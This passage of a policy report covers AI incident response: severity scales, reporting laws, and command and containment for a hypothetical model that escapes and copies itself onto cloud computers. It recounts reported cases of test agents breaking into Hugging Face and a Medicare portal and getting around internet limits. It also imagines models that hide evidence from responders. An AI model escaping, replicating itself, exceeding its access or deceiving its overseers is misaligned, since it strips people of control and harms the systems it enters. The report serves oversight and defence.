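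This is good evidence that AI can find and repair flaws in software that engineers can easily test and replace. Waterworks are harder to repair this way, because their control equipment often stays in service for decades and an untested repair could itself stop the pumps. The CrowdStrike failure began with a security update, which is a good reason to install any repair on a few machines first. That delays the full rollout, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes. A sensible compromise is to try the repair at one waterworks for a day or two, with a crew ready to take over by hand, before installing it at the others.

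A tool that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

### Medicines and food

Faster development of vaccines and drugs would be the most valuable protection against a pathogen designed with AI. Regulators approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a plan to cut that to 100 days for a future pandemic. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting that target for COVID-19 would have saved about 8 million more lives.

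That estimate assumes a vaccine that works, and scientists had a head start with COVID-19 because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. Someone designing a pathogen might choose one that existing vaccines and drugs cannot stop, making stockpiles of those drugs much less useful. Reusable respirators and cleaner indoor air protect against almost any airborne germ, including one that nobody has identified. They would also help in an ordinary influenza season, so a government would benefit from buying them even if no attack came.

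Food becomes the main problem only in far larger disasters. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies two kinds. In one, smoke or ash from a nuclear war or a supereruption blocks sunlight, and crops fail for years. In the other, electricity and industry fail across the world, perhaps because of a solar storm or a cyberattack, and farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, several of them at ALLFED, estimated in 2024 that yields of the main crops would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year after an industrial collapse, and by 35 to 48 per cent once stocks of these supplies ran out.

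A shortage of sunlight and a worldwide power failure call for different food plans. ALLFED's proposals for a sunlight shortage include seaweed, sugar that factories make from wood, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. The factory-made foods would be almost useless in a worldwide power failure, when the better options are to feed people the grain that now goes to livestock, grow crops such as clover that put nitrogen back into the soil, and keep trade going. Planners worried about AI-assisted attacks on electricity should put these options first.

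The evidence for nearly all of this comes from models and small trials, and nobody has had to expand production in a real emergency. Planning takes little effort compared with the scale of the harm, since much of it is working out which factories could convert and which crops would grow where. Such planning would make no difference in the water scenario, where lorries can bring food from the next region.

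### Household stocks

In 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies, and Sweden advises its people to prepare for a week. Household stocks help mainly by giving responders more time.

If a third of the 600,000 people in the water scenario have 30 litres each at home, enough for three days at 10 litres a day, the region needs 40 tankers during those days instead of 60. Three days may be just long enough for more distant regions to send tankers.

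At 30 litres each for three days, a family of four would need to store 120 litres of water, which weighs 120 kilograms. Many people in small flats have no room for it, and others cannot afford the containers or lift them. Storing only drinking water, at three litres per person a day, would reduce the total to 36 litres but leave nothing for washing. A national campaign for home storage would therefore protect people with space and money first. Officials could send some of the tankers those households no longer need to care homes and crowded housing, and give containers to people who ask for them.

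### What is still missing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists resilience measures for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and AI-generated media, along with some that apply to many risks. Most of the examples come from disasters that did not involve AI, and there is little concrete evidence that the measures work for AI. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated media are still at an early stage. The list has no separate entry for loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues also left it out of their framework, because researchers had not defined it well enough to measure a country's capacity to deal with it.

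Funding is also short. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million for projects to protect society's systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the report does not give the share for resilience. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, but no similar figure exists for AI.

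Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research listed societal resilience separately for the first time, because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that preventing harm was not enough. The gaps they identified include ways to monitor AI agents in use, shared incident reporting, and infrastructure for detecting and undoing the harm that agents cause. They also noted that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Research alone will therefore not close these gaps, because somebody also has to make companies use the results.

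### Which measures help when a model escapes

Most of the harm in the loss-of-control scenario comes from shutting things down. The table therefore separates each measure's effect on the copies of the model from its effect on the public.

| Measure | Effect on the copies | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures at hospitals and the ambulance service | None directly | Patients still get care |
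| A second cloud company for hospital systems | None | Appointments continue when a data centre closes |
| A locally run spare model for emergency calls | None | The ambulance service keeps its usual speed |
| Faster software repair | None, because the copy pays for its computers | None |
| Vaccines, food plans and household stocks | None | None |
| Compensation from the developer | None | Covers some losses afterwards |
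| Identity checks on new cloud customers | May block or delay new copies | Fewer shutdowns |

Punishment, one of the two forms of avoidance, does not deter the copied model either, though the threat of prosecution might make its developer more careful beforehand.

Paper procedures could still help responders by making a shutdown easier to order. If the nine hospitals had been able to manage without the second cloud company's data centre, officials might have closed it on day 7 instead of day 10. Responders would then have removed the copies there when they occupied 10 computers rather than 20. The third company's share would still have reached 80 computers by day 16, because responders had no contact abroad and nobody there would have acted sooner.

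Adding cloud companies also has a drawback. Each one that rents out suitable computers is another place where a copy of an AI system can run undetected, and another company that officials have to reach and whose contact details they have to keep up to date. This is a weak argument against hospitals having backup suppliers, since the cloud companies exist anyway.

The other measures become important if containment fails. If the third company never answered, the copies would spread from 80 computers on day 16 to about 2,560 on day 31. If the model only took on more programming jobs, tankers and food stocks would be of little use. If it began attacking water companies for money, several regions could face the water scenario at once and could not count on borrowing each other's tankers.

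## Reporting an AI incident and deciding how serious it is

In the loss-of-control scenario, officials first heard of the escaped model by telephone on day 6, and then had to decide whether to wake a minister. Reporting laws should lead to earlier calls, and a severity scale helps the official who answers judge how serious the incident is.

### Two scales that work

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), and each step up means an event roughly ten times as severe. Officials rate an event on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that keep radioactive material inside a plant, and loss of safety systems, then use the highest of the three ratings.

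Near misses are therefore rated too. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs power station in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation. The fire is rated 3, the highest rating for weakened defences alone. Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, is rated 5, although little radiation escaped.

Under the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, the country where an event happens rates it, and governments may be slow to announce bad news about themselves. Japan rated the Fukushima accident 4 on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. Engineers could not see inside the reactors at first, so the delay was not necessarily all due to reluctance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the scale, tells countries to use it to explain events to the public and to base emergency measures on other criteria.

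American officials use their scale for cyber incidents to decide how to respond. An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant, which brings federal agencies together in a coordination group. The table gives a judgement of where the water scenario falls on the scale.

| Level | Meaning | Water scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or negligible | Day 1, 3 a.m.: the night shift suspects a software fault |
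| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider effects | |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider effects | |
| 3, orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on public safety, national security or the economy | |
| 4, red | Likely to have a significant effect | Day 1, 9 a.m.: a ransom demand arrives, with about a day's water left |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the government's stability or lives | Day 1, 6 p.m.: the contractor finds the intruders in both neighbouring companies |

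The incident goes from white to black in 15 hours, before any taps run dry, because the levels describe expected effects. Some officials would stop at red because the neighbours can still run their waterworks by hand. That argument is worth having, but it is much shorter than one about what "serious" means. Without a fixed scale, whoever briefs the minister first decides how serious the incident sounds.

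The US plans for a black-level attack are part of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016, although news reports in November 2026 made them sound new. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Newsweek report, adds that the US cybersecurity agency published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. The warnings about AI in these reports come from former officials, who fear that hackers now move faster than the people defending government systems.

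The American scale would be hard to use for an escaped model. On day 5 the copy has harmed nobody, and no one can predict what it will do, so an official could justify either the lowest rating (white) or the highest (black). An AI scale needs some triggers that do not depend on predicting the damage.

### Eight criteria for AI

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed such triggers, using the state of regulation in April 2026 as a baseline. Its framework is for deciding when an incident in one country should concern others. There are three possible outcomes: *escalate* means that countries need to coordinate, *alert* means that they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means that no international response is necessary. Assessors work through eight criteria in order.

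| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a cause, and how sure are the assessors? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as it may for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate, even if nobody has come to harm |
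| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? | Severe harm counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need several countries? | Escalate if the harm is severe, otherwise alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts separately towards escalation |
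| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that others share? | If so, alert |

(A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model.)

The immediate triggers come from a public health rule that governments must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. The pattern criterion comes from EU rules that require banks to add together computer failures with the same root cause. It matters for harms that look small one at a time. Users of Grok, a chatbot with an image generator, made about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, and millions together 4 or 5.

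Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a spying campaign by state-backed hackers.

They worked less well elsewhere. The paper puts the Grok images and a cluster of psychological harm to chatbot users under escalate because their combined severity was high enough, but it reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category on the scale's numerical descriptions. The assessors must have relied on their own judgement. The framework also discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the first criterion can remove a case before anyone considers the immediate triggers. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the framework because officials can rarely establish it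 in the first hours, but officials often can't establish AI's role that early either.

Some harms are continuous, with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A system that raised an alert whenever such cases existed would do so constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks handle fraud. Banks always expect some fraud and escalate only when losses pass an agreed limit. If the share of users at risk rose to 0.10 per cent and stayed there for a month, for instance, the company would have to report the increase of about 200,000 people. Regulators would first need developers to measure the same thing, which developers do not yet do.

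The paper offers the framework to "legitimate decision-makers" without saying who they are. This is a gap because developers see most hazards first and have the least reason to report them.

### The reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

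| Law | Who reports | To whom | What | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | 72 hours after establishing that one occurred |
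| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

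The 72-hour figure comes from the New York governor's announcement in December 2025. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report under SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

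The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July. It is less clear whether the delay covers the reporting duty in Article 73. The European Commission's proposal delayed the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in another chapter. If the final text did the same, the reporting duty formally began in August 2026 but will apply to little until the definition takes effect. The duty on general-purpose models does not depend on that definition.

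These laws mostly require reports only after harm has happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. Three of the four kinds involve harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

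A developer whose model's weights had leaked could therefore wait to report it until somebody got hurt, and it might never learn of the harm, which would happen on other people's computers. California's legislators narrowed some of the categories to actual harm while they were considering the bill.

No government appears to have published how many reports it has received. California's first annual summary is due in 2027. Under SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, the summary will go to the governor and the legislature and must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying, Mission Local reported.

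The closest thing to a figure comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state said the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer cases. The company replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The number came out through an investigation, so it doesn't measure how well the reporting system works.

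### Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither incident injured anyone, and they came to light in different ways.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
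|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | Mid-July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Victim notices | Within days, by itself | Only when OpenAI writes |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | After the victim has called the FBI | 10 September |
| Public finds out | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the Australian government |

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Saunders's *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* cites a Reuters report that the evidence had been in OpenAI's logs for more than a week. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the news agency's account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

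OpenAI could have known earlier. In its technical report of 26 August, it conceded that it had missed and failed to act on warning signs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) dates those signs to weeks before the attack, and Mission Local traces the first irregular activity to May. It is still unclear how much the company understood at each point, because the outside investigators agreed to look only at 26 June to 13 July and not to judge how well OpenAI responded.

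On 10 August an official of California's emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena had checked the attack against each clause of the fourth kind of incident and also doubted that it qualified. The agents arguably used deception, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a break-out. But an attack that caused little financial damage and no injuries hardly proves that a catastrophe has become more likely. They point out that officials would need the details of an incident to judge whether the risk has risen, but are supposed to get those details from the report.

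The Medicare case was slower at every stage. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the July attack, then took at least 29 days to tell anybody. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

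It sent the news by email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 15 September, they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident's impact as low, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

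A shorter legal deadline for reporting would have removed only part of this delay. Of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email, up to 55 passed before OpenAI noticed anything. SB 53's 15-day limit, had it applied, would have brought the email forward from 10 September to 27 August, and New York's 72-hour limit would have brought it forward to 15 August. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 55 days. OpenAI now supports a legal duty to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help, but a monitoring duty alone would not require companies to report what they find.

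### Rating four incidents

The ratings in the table are judgements, made by applying the criteria of Gomez and colleagues to both cases and both running scenarios. The table leaves out scope because none of the four would obviously fall under an exclusion.

| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Water scenario | Loss-of-control scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI a cause | Yes | Yes | Unknown until day 4 | Yes |
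| Immediate trigger | Yes, loss of control | Doubtful | No | Yes, a copy has left |
| Shared root cause | Yes, earlier break-outs | Yes, other OpenAI incidents | Yes, one contractor | None known |
| Severity, 1 to 5 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Several countries needed | No | Partly, for information | No | Yes |
| Irreversible harm across borders | No | No | No | Not yet |
| Near miss | Yes | Yes | Yes, the neighbouring companies | Yes |
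| Outcome | Escalate | Alert | Alert | Escalate |

The Medicare rating depends on what "loss of control" means. If it includes any break-in that nobody ordered, the case goes straight to escalate. If it means that the developer can no longer stop the system, the case is an alert. Gomez and colleagues seem to take the second view, since they rated it only an alert when an AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had turned down its work. A government would have to write down the definition before using the criteria.

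Services Australia's "low" rating accurately reflected the damage, since the agent saw no patient records. But the agency was rating one event by its effects, and it could not have known how many other organisations OpenAI's agents had entered. A nuclear regulator would also have asked which safety systems had failed.

The water scenario causes by far the most harm of the four but still gets only an alert, because the criteria are meant to show when countries must act together. They should not replace a national scale. Before day 4, when the developer recognises the account it closed, an assessor who applied the first criterion strictly would discard the case. Treating "cause unknown" as "possibly AI" would avoid this, and the confidence levels in the first criterion allow it.

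National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes an October 2026 definition from three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, that would make some of these decisions easier. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is a case that came close. The definition doesn't require harm, so Hugging Face, Medicare and the loss-of-control scenario would all count. The water scenario would not, because criminals gave the instructions. The agencies ask developers to score severity, notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and report incidents and near misses to the government, but all of this is voluntary.

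### How soon, and to whom

In the loss-of-control scenario, the developer confirms the escape on day 5, when the copy is on about 25 computers. That number doubles every three days. The table shows how many computers the copy would be on if the developer used all the time a law allowed and nobody else acted.

| Deadline | Day of the report | Computers running the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 | 32 |
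| 72 hours | 8 | 50 |
| 5 days | 10 | 80 |
| 15 days | 20 | 800 |

The EU's voluntary code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself to outside systems. SB 53 would probably not require a report in this case, because nobody has been injured and the model may not have deceived anyone.

Companies object that early reports take engineers away from the emergency and are often wrong. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies send a short notice immediately and a full report when the incident is over, or sooner if officials ask. This deals with most of the objection. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports on lesser events, and setting minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking for problems.

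California's emergency office says that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and too many trivial reports can overwhelm an office. But the volume seems manageable. If five developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, the office would get 400 short notices, about eight a week. How to sort incident reports is one of the early design choices that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

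Every three months, large developers already send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A quarterly summary is a reasonable place to report minor incidents, but it is far too slow for reporting that a model has been copied.

The developer should supply the facts but not set the severity level, for the same reason that Japan was badly placed to rate Fukushima. The victim should not set it either, because it sees only one event. The best candidate is a public office that receives every developer's reports, can be reached by phone at night, and keeps a list of contacts in other countries. Had such an office existed in August 2026, it could have compared the Medicare intrusion with the attack on Hugging Face and phoned Canberra, so nobody would have had to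 find the news in a shared inbox.

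## Command, containment and recovery in an AI emergency

After rating an AI incident as serious, an official still has to decide whom to alert and what to ask of them. Emergency managers take much the same steps in any disaster. They name a lead, find out what is happening, limit the spread, inform the public and other governments, restore services and declare the emergency over. In practice, these steps overlap. Limiting the spread is probably the hardest step in an AI emergency, because private companies control the models and the computers they run on.

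### Naming a lead

The British government decides in advance which department will lead on each kind of emergency. The environment department, for instance, leads on water supplies. During the California wildfires of 1970, crews from different agencies could not reach one another by radio and obeyed different commanders. In response, American fire services developed the Incident Command System, which gives each incident one commander, or a joint command that agrees on one set of objectives.

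In the water scenario, the lead department is useful from the first evening because somebody has to settle disputes within an hour or two. The police want the control computers left untouched as evidence, the engineers want to wipe and rebuild them, and three water companies want the same tankers. Learning on day 4 that the criminals used AI is no reason to change the lead department, because the region's main problem is still the water supply.

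No agency is the obvious lead in the loss-of-control scenario. In Britain, the technology department knows the developer, the cyber agency knows how to trace intruders, the foreign ministry has to contact the third cloud company's home government, and the health department is responsible for the ambulances. American rules for major cyberattacks put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and the cybersecurity agency in charge of helping victims, but when a model escapes, the FBI has no human attacker to pursue.

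The technology department could lead on containment and the health department on protecting patients, with the Cabinet Office deciding when the two conflict. These aims would conflict on day 10, when closing the second company's data centre would stop the appointment systems of nine hospitals. If nobody has settled the arrangement beforehand, officials will spend part of day 6 negotiating it.

### Finding out what is happening

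Disaster managers try to keep a *single operational picture*, one account of events that everybody works from. One team writes it, marks how reliable each statement is, and issues a new version at fixed times, so that the health minister and the police use the same numbers. The table below is an illustrative version for the loss-of-control scenario.

| Question | Answer at 6 p.m. on day 7 | Source | Confidence |
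|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the model running? | At two cloud companies, after another closed its account | The cloud companies | High for the copies found so far |
| On how many computers? | About 20 | Billing records | Medium, since investigators may have missed some accounts |
| What is it doing? | Paid programming jobs | Payment records and job websites | Medium |
| Would it resist a shutdown? | Unknown | None | None |
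| Who has lost a service? | The ambulance service and other users of the developer's public models | Health department and the developer | High |

Most of these answers come from private companies, so officials need a named person at each company who will answer calls at night. The question about resistance is the hardest to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception, but the evidence for them would mostly be in the developer's logs.

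A count of computers also goes out of date quickly. If the number doubles every three days, the true figure is 26 per cent higher than a day-old count. If it doubled every hour, it would grow about 4,000-fold between two meetings twelve hours apart. No committee could keep up with that, so junior staff would need permission to act before it met.

The tools that responders use may also be unreliable. Operators in the water scenario cannot trust the readings on their screens, so the company has to send people to the pumps with test kits. An AI system could mislead responders in less obvious ways. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that suggests improvements to the security meant to contain it, and the company's scientists do not always understand its suggestions. If the cloud companies in the loss-of-control scenario used another copy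 of the escaped model to search their records, that copy might hide evidence of the escape.

Responders therefore need a list of their tools that rely on the suspect model, and a way to work without them. For example, they could keep telephone numbers on paper, use software from another supplier and have people read a sample of the records. These methods are slower, so officials might reasonably keep using the tools for tasks where a wrong answer would be easy to spot.

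### Limiting the spread

In many countries, health officials can order an infected person to stay at home, but few governments have a comparable power over a cloud company's customers. In the loss-of-control scenario, the first cloud company can close the account under its own contract, without an order. The second company has a harder choice, because switching off a data centre harms customers who have done nothing wrong. It would probably want a promise of compensation and a legal order, which would give it some protection if those customers sued.

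Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends *circuit-breakers*, automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. American stock markets already use them, halting trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day and closing until the next day if it falls 20 per cent. For a hostile system he recommends step-by-step escalation. More senior officials should authorise each harsher measure and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

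The distinction is useful but hard to apply early. On day 5 nobody knows whether the model copied itself because of a bug or because it was avoiding control. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, and he acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell the two apart.

He sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures close at most a single data centre, class 1 measures restrict computing or networks more widely, and class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. The loss-of-control scenario needs only class 0 measures, but three companies and two governments have to agree to them. Planners should therefore also consider how many organisations must agree to a measure.

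He also suggests that a measure is justified once damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measure would cause. This rule works badly for incidents that grow. Suppose the copies have done £1 million of damage by day 10, the damage doubles every three days, and closing the data centre costs £16 million. The rule would make officials wait until day 22, when the model would be on 16 times as many computers and closing one data centre would no longer be enough. Officials would do better to compare the cost of the measure with the damage they expect if they wait.

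A government could specify in advance who may give which orders in an AI emergency. In the following illustrative scheme, orders that harm more people are harder to give.

| Order | Who may give it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Close a customer's account and keep its records | Duty officer in the technology department | 24 hours |
| Switch off a data centre | A minister, after warning the hospitals and emergency services that use it | 3 days |
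| Restrict networks across a region | The prime minister | 2 days |

With this scheme, the first cloud company could have closed the account on day 6, when the model was on about 32 computers, instead of day 7, when it was on 40. The gain is modest because most of the delay came before officials heard anything and after they ran out of contacts abroad. The scheme would help more if the copies spread faster.

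Containment comes too late to help much in the water scenario. The neighbouring companies limit the spread by disconnecting on the first evening, and the model's developer can only close the criminals' other accounts. Closing them is still worthwhile because the criminals may be planning another attack.

### When a company acts alone

Companies made some of the most important containment decisions of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

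The September pause was broader. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

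A company can stop its own computers faster than any government could order it to, and needs no new law to do so. But OpenAI also chose how long the August pause would last and how much safety was enough to end the September one. Outsiders could not check whether its confidence was justified. Competitors were free to carry on, so the company had a commercial reason to restart early, even if it did not act on it.

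A pause also does nothing about a copy that has already left the developer's systems. In the loss-of-control scenario, the developer stops its own work with the model on day 5, but the number of copies on other companies' computers keeps doubling.

### Informing the public

In a disaster, officials should tell people what has happened, what they should do, what is still unknown and when the next announcement will come. In the water scenario, residents need to know where the tankers will stop and that they must boil the water that returns on day 6. Officials should give the same instructions by radio, loudspeaker and leaflet, because criminals with an AI model could easily send out convincing false instructions.

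In the loss-of-control scenario, the developer suspends its public models on day 7, but the public hears nothing until the data centre closes on day 10. Every customer would notice the suspension, and rumours would spread over those three days. Officials should therefore make an announcement on day 7, even though most people can do little in response. They could say which services have stopped, how to call an ambulance and that nobody has been hurt, and leave out which cloud companies they are searching, in case the model is reading the news.

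### Informing other governments

Governments set up crisis lines because delays in communication can be dangerous. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. An AI incident could also cause a misunderstanding between governments. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

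In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the agreement in almost the same words. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it AI.

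Neither text defines an incident or specifies who will answer the calls. In October, three US agencies published a definition of a control incident that would be a reasonable starting point, because it covers cases in which nobody has been hurt. In a speech reported on 11 November by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

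Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported the same day that officials still had to settle the details of the channel. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions this. As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that the channel was working.

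Officials also need information to pass on through a channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law requires AI companies to report security incidents to the government. China has more rules, but several bodies share oversight of AI. An American official might learn of an escape from a newspaper and have nothing new to tell Beijing.

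Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact may help. The two countries' armed forces have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in early November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

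A direct line between Washington and Beijing would help in the loss-of-control scenario only if the third cloud company were in one of those countries and the developer in the other. A wider network would be more useful. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already have 24-hour contact points, which could help police find the criminals in the water scenario. But the network exists for criminal investigations, and it is unclear whether a model copying itself would involve a crime. Governments could extend the network to cover loss of control, or set up a similar one for that purpose.

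### Restoring services

Responders should restore service first to the people who would suffer most from waiting. In the water scenario, the only waterworks running on day 6 should supply hospitals and care homes before car washes. Engineers have to finish rebuilding the control systems before reconnecting them, or the intruders could return.

Gruetzemacher similarly argues that if officials lift containment measures while a copy of the AI survives, they will face the same threat again. He distinguishes containment, which stops the harm from growing, from *neutralisation*, which removes the threat, and recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for checks.

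Waiting until every computer is clean could keep hospitals offline for a long time. Suppose the closed data centre has 2,000 customers and engineers can check 200 a day. Checking them all would take ten days, but if the engineers start with the nine hospitals, those could have their appointment systems back on the first day. The hospitals' section would need to stay cut off from the rest until all the checks were finished.

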